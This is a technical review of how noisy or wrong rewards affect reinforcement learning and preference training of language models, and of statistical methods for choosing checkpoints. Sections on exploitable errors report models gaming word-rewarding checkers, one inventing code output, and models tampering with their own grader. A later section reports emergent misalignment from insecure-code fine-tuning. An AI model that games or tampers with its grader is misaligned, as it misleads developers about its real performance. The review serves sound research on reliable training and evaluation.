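Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on mathematics problems with wrong answer keys. When every key was wrong, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, ended 9 points below that of a model trained on correct keys. When half were wrong, accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school competition, showed signs of collapse after 400 steps, while the model trained on correct keys kept improving. Five variants of GRPO, some designed to cope with noise, did no better.

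Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short Python programs and inverted some of the test results. Late in training, its average score at every noise rate up to 20% was within 1 point of the 89.0 reached without noise. The score was 2.0 points lower than without noise at a 30% noise rate, 8.4 lower at 40% and 53.5 lower at 50%. The small differences are uncertain, since the confidence interval at 20% noise includes a drop of 2.9 points.

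| | Zhu and Kang | Plesner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mainly Qwen3 8B |
| Training questions | 12,769 | 374 |
| Error | The answer key is wrong | The test results for a whole group of answers are inverted |
| On the next pass | Same error | New random draw |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000001 |
| Length compared | 600 steps, 3 passes | 260 steps, about 33 passes |

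The two noise rates measure different things, and at 50% the supposedly tolerable noise did far more damage. Plesner's model lost 53.5 points when half of all grades were inverted at random, which leaves J = 0 on every question. The GRPO variants that Zhu and Kang tested lost 3.1 to 7.3 points when half the answer keys were wrong, with grades on the remaining questions still perfect.

At lower error rates, it matters more whether the same error repeats. Plesner's model was trained on each question about 33 times, with errors redrawn each time, so most of its grades for any one question were right. With a wrong answer key, the correct answer is marked wrong every time, so FN for that question is 100% and J can't rise above zero. Zhu and Kang also took their wrong answers from the same model's earlier mistakes, which the model could easily reproduce. Its average training reward was 149% higher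 with wrong keys than with correct ones.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, also attribute the disagreement to the difference between random flips and wrong labels that follow the model's own errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct answers with a model's most frequent wrong answer, and in most settings test performance stayed close to the clean result with up to 30% of the answers wrong. Zhu and Kang report that no amount of noise was safe, but their average loss at 10% noise was only 1.5 points, so part of the dispute is about whether a loss that small matters.

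The model makes a difference too. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even when up to 70% of the training answers were wrong. A Llama model learned wrong mathematics answers almost as easily as correct ones.

Data checks explain why some earlier results looked better. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that training on entirely wrong answers came within 5% of clean training on MATH-500. When Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of those "wrong" answers, eight were correct, usually because a problem had several valid answers or the checker had missed an equivalent form. They removed 16.4% of the dataset before their own experiments. Plesner and colleagues confirmed that their reference solutions passed the tests, but tests can also pass faulty programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out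 that errors in a real test suite persist from one training pass to the next, unlike flipped grades that experimenters redraw.

Run length could also matter. At 64 questions per step, Zhu and Kang's model goes through all its questions once every 200 steps. When every answer key was wrong, average accuracy peaked at about step 200 and then declined, and they describe no recovery by step 600. The trouble on AIME began at about the start of the third pass. This timing fits a model that memorizes repeated errors, like the reward models that did best after one epoch. But Zhu and Kang didn't vary the number of passes separately from the number of steps, and their AIME tests contain only about 60 problems, so a single problem changes accuracy by 1.7 points.

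Plesner's comparison ended at about step 260 and used a learning rate one fifth as large, so it might have missed a later decline at moderate noise rates. At 50% noise, the best scores of the four runs averaged 59.9, up from 48.7 before training, but the average score had fallen to 34.7 by step 259. The early gain may have come from a penalty for failing to produce code, which the team never corrupted.

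Even random errors at the same rate can have different effects. When Plesner and colleagues inverted all the results for 10% of groups, the final score was 88.3, against 88.4 with clean grades. When they inverted the results for 10% of individual answers, the score was 86.3, though only two runs support that figure. Inverting a whole group's results reverses the update from that group, which partly cancels the correct updates, whereas inverting the results for individual answers changes which answers in a group look best.

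### Errors that a model can exploit

In the random-flip experiments, the model couldn't make a false positive more likely. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made this possible in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. They generated new questions for every step and tracked true accuracy throughout.

Random errors mostly delayed learning, but rewarding chosen words did lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with correct grades, 64.3% when the checker rewarded "Certainly" and 0.6% when it rewarded "python". With "Certainly", the model added the word to otherwise sensible working. With "python", it wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can happen even if the checker makes very few false positives at the start,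 because the model learns to trigger more of them.

Gupta and Joshi describe a "rebound" in models that can tamper with their own grader. The models' first attempts to tamper fail and they go back to legitimate solutions, but later attempts succeed and accuracy collapses. A developer who saw only the temporary improvement might think the problem had gone away.

Language models used as checkers make exploitable errors even when experimenters don't add any. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 70.4 by step 39 and ended at 65.2, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 87.1 and ended at 86.9. These are single runs, but the first looks like ordinary overoptimization.

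### The report of double descent in deep reinforcement learning

In *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025) report an epoch-wise double descent in agents that learn by trial and error. They used Frozen-Lake, a small game in which an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, and varied the size of the agent's network from one layer of 64 units to three layers of 128. They do not describe any noise in the rewards.

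They measured policy entropy, which is how uncertain the agent is about its next move. With four possible moves, entropy is 1.39 if all are equally likely and zero if the agent always picks the same one. For a network with three layers of 64 units, average entropy fell, rose around episode 3,500 and fell again.

That curve has the right shape, but it doesn't show that the agent got worse and then better, because an agent that always walks into the same hole also has zero entropy. Veselý and colleagues interpret the final fall as better generalization, but they did not test the agents in unfamiliar environments. They list that as the next step and call their findings preliminary.

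*On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features* (Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) gives firmer evidence for a different effect. The researchers studied how well a model estimates the future reward from each state of an environment. The error peaked when the model had about as many parameters as the number of distinct states it had visited, and fell again for larger models. Their theory predicts this peak, which disappears when the model has visited every state. But they compared models of different sizes, using a method that solves for the weights directly, so the result doesn't show what happens when one model is trained for longer. They also didn't study wrong rewards.

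### What carries over to human preferences

As with automatic grades, RLHF helps only while better answers tend to get higher scores. But the tolerance for random flips mostly doesn't carry over, because the policy trains against a reward model that gives the same answer the same score every time. Even if annotators' mistakes were random, any distortion they caused in the reward model would stay fixed for the whole run, which is closer to a wrong answer key than to Plesner's redrawn errors.

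Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of mistakes people had actually made. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372. Five models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than the same models trained on the originals. A correction designed for random errors did not reliably close the gap. However, many preference pairs, unlike database queries, have no correct answer to restore.

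A bias that annotators share is more like the checker that rewards "Certainly", because it favours the same habit on every prompt. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers a reason why shared errors can be damaging. It analyses models rewarded for agreeing with their own majority vote, which improve at first and eventually collapse. In Ding's model, adding training problems slows the changes specific to each problem, but a change common to all of them grows just as fast. If human feedback behaves similarly, collecting more prompts would dilute random mistakes but not a shared preference for long answers. The comparison is imperfect because the majority vote changes with the model, while a finished set of human labels does not.

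With pass-or-fail grades, GRPO has nothing left to reinforce once the checker accepts every answer in a group, because all the grades are equal. This is why some of Egashira's models levelled off instead of collapsing. A learned reward model gives finer-grained scores, so training can keep favouring answers that score slightly higher long after their quality has started to fall.

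## Choosing a checkpoint when the labels are noisy

When a model starts to get worse during training, the developer has to decide whether to stop. If quality would later recover and pass its first peak, stopping gives up a better model. Otherwise, further training wastes compute, and a developer who releases the final model releases one that is worse than an earlier checkpoint. Among image classifiers, some of Stephenson and Lee's networks were best at the end of training, while Baygorrea and Gomes's digit classifier never recovered.

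A developer who saves checkpoints can always go back to an earlier model, which removes most of the danger of continuing to train. But continuing still takes extra compute, and the developer has to find the best checkpoint, which is harder than it looks when judgments are noisy.

### Four stopping rules

The simplest rule is to stop at the first decline and keep the checkpoint before it. A more tolerant rule, fixed patience, is to stop after a set number of measurements without a new best. The other two rules are to finish the planned training and keep either the best checkpoint or the last one.

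Suppose a developer plans ten epochs and can measure the model's true win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed reference answer. In one run, the win rate rises steadily to 59%. In another, it peaks at 56% after epoch 2 and then falls to 44%. In a third, the win rates after each epoch are 52%, 56%, 54%, 52%, 51%, 53%, 55%, 57%, 58% and 59%. The table shows the win rate of the checkpoint that each rule keeps, followed by the number of epochs trained.

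| Rule | Steady rise | Peak, then decline | Dip, then recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decline | 59%, 10 epochs | 56%, 3 epochs | 56%, 3 epochs |
| Patience of 3 | 59%, 10 epochs | 56%, 5 epochs | 56%, 5 epochs |
| Best of all | 59%, 10 epochs | 56%, 10 epochs | 59%, 10 epochs |
| Last | 59%, 10 epochs | 44%, 10 epochs | 59%, 10 epochs |

A patience of six would have been enough to find the recovery here, but nobody knows the right number for a real preference run. In the two-speed regression, training took about nine times as long to beat the first low as to reach it, and Kubo's largest network took thousands of epochs to start recovering.

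Setting the patience too short can produce a less accurate model. Toner and Storkey compared image classifiers stopped after ten epochs without improvement on noisy validation labels with classifiers trained for the full 100 to 150 epochs. Stopping early gave the better model in 75% of settings. The gap was sometimes large, as on MNIST with random label errors and the standard loss, where stopping early gave 88% accuracy and the full run gave 34%. But on CIFAR-10 with errors that favoured particular wrong classes, the full run was about 4 to 10 points more accurate with four of the six loss functions.

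The more likely cause of the lost accuracy in those four cases is that ten epochs of patience were too few. The noisy validation labels were not the main cause, because stopping by clean labels also lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. The published figures are final accuracies, so they don't show whether accuracy dipped before it improved or only paused. Toner and Storkey warn that at noise rates of around 5% the second peak can be higher than the first, and they advise a large patience at those rates.

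Keeping the checkpoint with the best measured score tends to select one whose score is inflated by measurement error. If measurements were exact, this rule would never give a worse model than the other rules.

### How many judgments a dip requires

A win rate near 50%, measured from n independent judgments, has a standard error of √(0.25/n). With 500 judgments per checkpoint, that is 2.2 percentage points for each checkpoint and 3.2 points for the difference between two. Even if two checkpoints were equally good, the second would appear at least 3 points worse about one time in six.

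The first-decline rule is unreliable when errors are this large. If a model's true win rate rises by 2 points from one checkpoint to the next, the measured win rate still falls about 26% of the time. The chance of getting through four such steps without a false alarm is below 30%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test questions needed to detect a difference δ. For two win rates near 50%, measured on separate prompts, it becomes

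n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a 3-point dip therefore takes about 4,400 judgments per checkpoint. With the 256 judgments per checkpoint that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO, the smallest reliably detectable change would be about 12 points.

Noisy judgments make a dip much harder to detect. If a random quarter of the judgments are wrong, a real dip of 3 points shrinks to 1.5 points, by the formula for measured accuracy. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many judgments, or about 17,400 per checkpoint. One reliable judgment is then worth four noisy ones, so careful checking is worthwhile if it costs less than four times as much per judgment. With 15% of judgments wrong, a reliable one is worth about two noisy ones.

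### Shared prompts and direct comparisons

Testing both checkpoints on the same prompts helps because some prompts are harder to win than others, and much of that variation cancels out in the difference. Each checkpoint's luck in writing a good or bad answer does not cancel. Miller's general formula treats the two separately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²/K + σ²/K) / δ²

Here ω² measures how much the true difference between the checkpoints varies from prompt to prompt, σ² measures the random variation in a single answer (assumed equal for both checkpoints), and K is the number of answers each checkpoint generates per prompt.

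Suppose the chance of winning is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, so that σ² is 1/6. Suppose also that the two checkpoints' chances have a correlation of 0.9, as they might for neighbouring checkpoints, so that ω² is 1/60. Detecting a 3-point dip then takes:

| Design | Prompts per checkpoint | Judgments per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts, one answer each | 4,360 | 4,360 |
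| Same prompts, one answer each | 3,050 | 3,050 |
| Same prompts, ten answers each | 436 | 4,360 |

Sharing prompts cuts the number of judgments by about 30%. Writing ten answers per prompt reduces the number of prompts much further but brings the number of judgments back to its original level. The second approach is useful when good prompts are scarce, but not when judging is the main expense.

Miller's example of a 3-point difference needs only 969 questions because it assumes the answers don't vary by chance. It also mistakenly uses 1/9 for ω². The stated correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12, so the number of questions should be about 730.

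Random variation in a model's answers usually adds more noise to test results than the choice of questions does. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this across a large collection of model comparisons on tests with right and wrong answers. In one example, Wang compared two training runs from the same starting checkpoint on 500 software tasks. A task-by-task comparison put the difference between them at 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each run over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. The same averaging would help to confirm a slow recovery, but it could flatten a dip that lasted only two or three checkpoints.

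Wang also points out that a training curve measured on one fixed set of questions doesn't show the error that comes from the choice of questions. Even a smooth curve can be inaccurate for new prompts.

Having the judge compare two checkpoints' answers directly takes fewer judgments than comparing each checkpoint's answers with a reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the win rate against the reference drops from 50% at one checkpoint to 47% at the next, the later checkpoint should also win about 47% of direct comparisons with the earlier one. Detecting that difference takes about 2,200 judgments in total, compared with 8,700 for two separate win rates.

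Some of those judgments are unnecessary, because two checkpoints that write the same answer to a prompt get the same score on it, however good the answer is. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare checkpoints with fewer judgments. Long answers rarely match by chance, so one version of the method samples an answer from the starting model and tries to reuse it for a later checkpoint. If the later checkpoint is at least as likely as the starting model to give that answer, the method always reuses it. If the later checkpoint is only half as likely, the method reuses the answer half the time and otherwise draws a replacement. The replacements are drawn so that each checkpoint still gives every answer as often as it would if sampled separately.

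In three GRPO runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this lowered the combined cost of generating and scoring answers by 46% to 51% at the same precision. The savings should shrink as checkpoints move further apart, because they share fewer answers.

### Why the best-looking checkpoint disappoints

Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each gets its own 500 judgments. On average, the highest measured win rate will be 1.87 standard errors, or about 4 percentage points, above the true rate. The highest and lowest will be about 8 points apart, and a developer could easily see a peak, a decline and a recovery in the scores. Testing all 190 pairs of checkpoints at the 5% level would also produce nine or ten false differences on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends accounting for both the shared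 questions and the number of comparisons before ranking models.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate helps somewhat if the checkpoints really differ. If their true win rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, the chosen checkpoint will on average be about 0.8 points better than a typical one but will appear 4.6 points better. With 4,400 judgments per checkpoint, the real gain would be about 1.5 points.

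Published results can include the same kind of inflation. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with automatic grades, recalculated its results under different rules for choosing a checkpoint. Picking each run's best checkpoint, instead of comparing all runs at the same point in training, raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.0 points. Some of that gain may be real improvement. According to the paper, most work in the area doesn't specify which rule it used.

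The developer chooses a checkpoint using one set of prompts, then measures it once on a test set that played no part in the choice. The second score isn't inflated by good luck on the first set, but it still reflects mistakes that annotators share if the same people label both sets.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much of the apparent gain from choosing the best checkpoint is luck. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. They examined 75 such runs on mathematics and commonsense questions, most with 10 or 11 checkpoints. They split the test questions in half at random and chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 on the other.

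More validation data helped a little. In 60 mathematics runs, choosing the checkpoint with just over 300 validation questions instead of 32 raised accuracy on separate test questions by 0.32 points. But this was still not clearly better than keeping the last checkpoint, with a difference of 0.01 points (95% interval −0.33 to 0.35). With 1,024 commonsense questions in 12 new runs, the difference from the last checkpoint was 0.09 points, and the interval again included zero.

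In the 75 runs, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave an accuracy on average 0.76 points lower than using the last checkpoint. Barla and colleagues similarly found that, for DPO, the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs has a lower win rate than the best available checkpoint.

These results support choosing the last checkpoint only when training hasn't gone badly wrong. Chang and colleagues trained for at most 756 updates without adding wrong labels, and the gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was typically 3.5 points. In several of the preference runs that peaked and declined, the last checkpoint was far below the peak. A decline of 15 points is easy to detect with a few hundred judgments, so a developer can at least avoid the worst checkpoints.

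In reinforcement learning, no selection rule is clearly best either. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares several rules on three models of at most a billion parameters, trained on mathematics. The paper's own rule keeps the checkpoint that earned the highest rewards on the training questions where the model was least confident. It often did best, but many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. On one test, for example, choosing by validation reward gave an average of 52.5%, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points, compared with 47.5% for the last checkpoint. The paper's rule is riskier with noisy preferences, because the pairs a model is least sure about are often the close ones that people mislabel.

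### Does double descent need a noisy test set?

Errors in the evaluation labels might also make alignment appear to dip when it hasn't. In *Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing* (2021), Dubost, Hong and colleagues claim that double descent appears only when both the training and evaluation labels are noisy. If so, a developer with clean evaluation labels would never see double descent.

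One experiment used a small network to tell aeroplanes from ships, with 300 images for training and 300 for evaluation. In the noisy sets, 30 of the images labelled "aeroplane" showed ships. The evaluation loss rose and then fell when both sets contained such errors, but at most levelled off for a while when only the training set did.

The claim is too broad, because Nakkiran and colleagues found a second descent on the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test set. Dubost and colleagues measured loss, which depends on a network's confidence. Suppose 10% of the evaluation labels are wrong, and a network classifies every image correctly. As its confidence rises from 90% to 99.75%, its loss on the correct labels falls from 0.11 to almost zero, but its loss on the noisy labels rises from 0.33 to 0.60. If it later became less confident, its loss on the noisy labels would fall again without any change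 in its classifications. This may explain part of Dubost and colleagues' result, and it is a reason to track accuracy on clean labels instead of loss on noisy ones.

In their experiments on forecasting epileptic seizures, the evaluation loss rose and then fell for six of nine patients. In one comparison, the team saw the rise and fall when it evaluated often, but not when it evaluated only every 30 epochs. A developer who saves few checkpoints could miss a recovery in the same way.

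For some patients, the loss was lower before the rise than after it. Dubost and colleagues recommend ignoring that early low, arguing that the model had probably only memorized its training data. That is poor advice for choosing a checkpoint, because a developer can check whether the early low was luck by testing the models from before and after the rise on fresh data.

### Earlier checkpoints and harmful training data

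Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, give the clearest example of an earlier checkpoint being safer. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned 12 open models on code with security flaws and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Both copies completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another language model scored the completions. One opening was about what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust. A copy trained on secure code described ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

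Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Another three did so in one run. For each of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the latest checkpoint that was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. In five runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the insecure-code task by that checkpoint. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint came at step 8 of 40, when the model had learned 93% of the task.

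Early stopping worked less well when the training data were closer to the behaviour being tested. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and no run had a checkpoint that had learned 90% of the task and was still safe. Even with insecure code, truthfulness sometimes declined almost immediately. In one run, the last safe checkpoint had learned 6% of the task, and in another it had learned none.

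"Safe" here means only that the test found no significant difference. With 720 scored completions per model, a small difference could have gone undetected. An early checkpoint may also have hidden problems. In one of the two consistently affected models, an early checkpoint behaved much like the fully trained version when given prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

In a noisy preference dataset, the correct labels are usually the majority and counteract the wrong ones, whereas every insecure example pushed these models in the same direction. Each run also lasted only one epoch, so the models weren't repeatedly memorizing scattered errors. The insecure examples are most like a bias that annotators share. The experiment supports saving early checkpoints, but it isn't evidence that alignment would recover if training continued after a decline, since several models were most misaligned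 late in training.

It also shows why a developer shouldn't rely only on performance on the training task. The models had almost finished learning to write insecure code when their wider behaviour began to deteriorate. A developer who tracked only the coding task would have seen the model still improving slightly.

### A practical procedure

The developer should decide which checkpoints to save before training starts. Many DPO runs peaked within the first quarter of an epoch, so about ten checkpoints in the first epoch is a sensible minimum. Policy optimization also needs closely spaced checkpoints early in training. For a reward model trained over many epochs, the developer could save several checkpoints in the first epoch, one per epoch up to the tenth, and then one each time the epoch count grows by a fifth. Going from 10 epochs to 1,000 this way adds about 25 checkpoints.

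Many training schedules also lower the learning rate almost to zero by the planned end. A flat curve at that point shows only that the model has stopped changing, so a run meant to look for a recovery needs a learning rate that stays high enough for the model to keep learning.

Four measurements help to explain a decline:

- **Accuracy on audited pairs.** Several careful reviewers check the labels on a held-out set, which should include pairs where the shorter answer is better. This measures how well a reward model or DPO policy ranks answers.
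- **Judged quality of new answers.** People, or a judge that the developer has checked against people, compare answers that the policy actually writes. Ranking accuracy can't replace this.
- **KL divergence from the starting model.** This allows fairer comparisons between runs that move at different speeds.
- **Fit to wrong labels.** The developer can reverse a few hundred audited labels in the training set and track how many of the reversed labels the model reproduces. In a set of 100,000 pairs, 500 reversals add only half a percentage point of noise.

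Together, these measurements can narrow down the cause of a decline:

| What happens as quality falls | Likely cause | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The model reproduces more of the reversed labels | Memorization of scattered errors | Keep the earlier checkpoint; consider a longer trial |
| KL grows and answers get worse, but few reversed labels are reproduced | Drift or overoptimization | Stop, or collect labels on the new answers |
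| Accuracy falls mainly on pairs where the shorter answer is better | A bias that annotators share | Correct the labels or change the instructions to annotators |

These causes can overlap. During policy optimization, any fit to wrong labels is already in the reward model, so the developer has to measure it before the policy starts training.

The developer can then choose a checkpoint in two stages. First, the developer tests every checkpoint on the same few hundred prompts. *PragReST* (2026), a study of how language models interpret implied meaning, follows a similar protocol and keeps its selection examples separate from its final tests. However, it scores checkpoints with the same reward it uses in training. With a learned reward model, doing this would favour the most overoptimized checkpoint, so the developer needs an independent judge.

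In the second stage, the developer compares a few finalists directly on fresh prompts, such as the first peak, the best later checkpoint and the last checkpoint. With three finalists, and the 5% false-alarm limit divided among the three pairwise tests, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,900 judgments per pair. If the first stage uses 500 judgments for each of 20 checkpoints, the two stages together take under 19,000 judgments, compared with 88,000 for measuring every checkpoint 4,400 times. If two finalists are too close to separate, the one with the lower KL is the more cautious choice.

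A longer run is easiest to justify for a reward model. The developer can first train a small version for many epochs. If its accuracy on audited pairs rises above its first peak in several runs with different random starting values, a full-sized trial is reasonable. But if a recovery has a 5% chance of adding 2 points, the expected gain is only 0.1 points, and the money might be better spent on new comparisons.

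Before a longer run of policy optimization, the developer can do a cheaper test. They sample many answers to each prompt from the starting model and have people judge the ones that the reward model ranks near the top. A longer run is worth trying only if the very highest-ranked answers are good.

In either case, the developer should decide in advance how much extra training to run, and should keep the first-peak checkpoint unless the later one does better in a comparison on fresh prompts.
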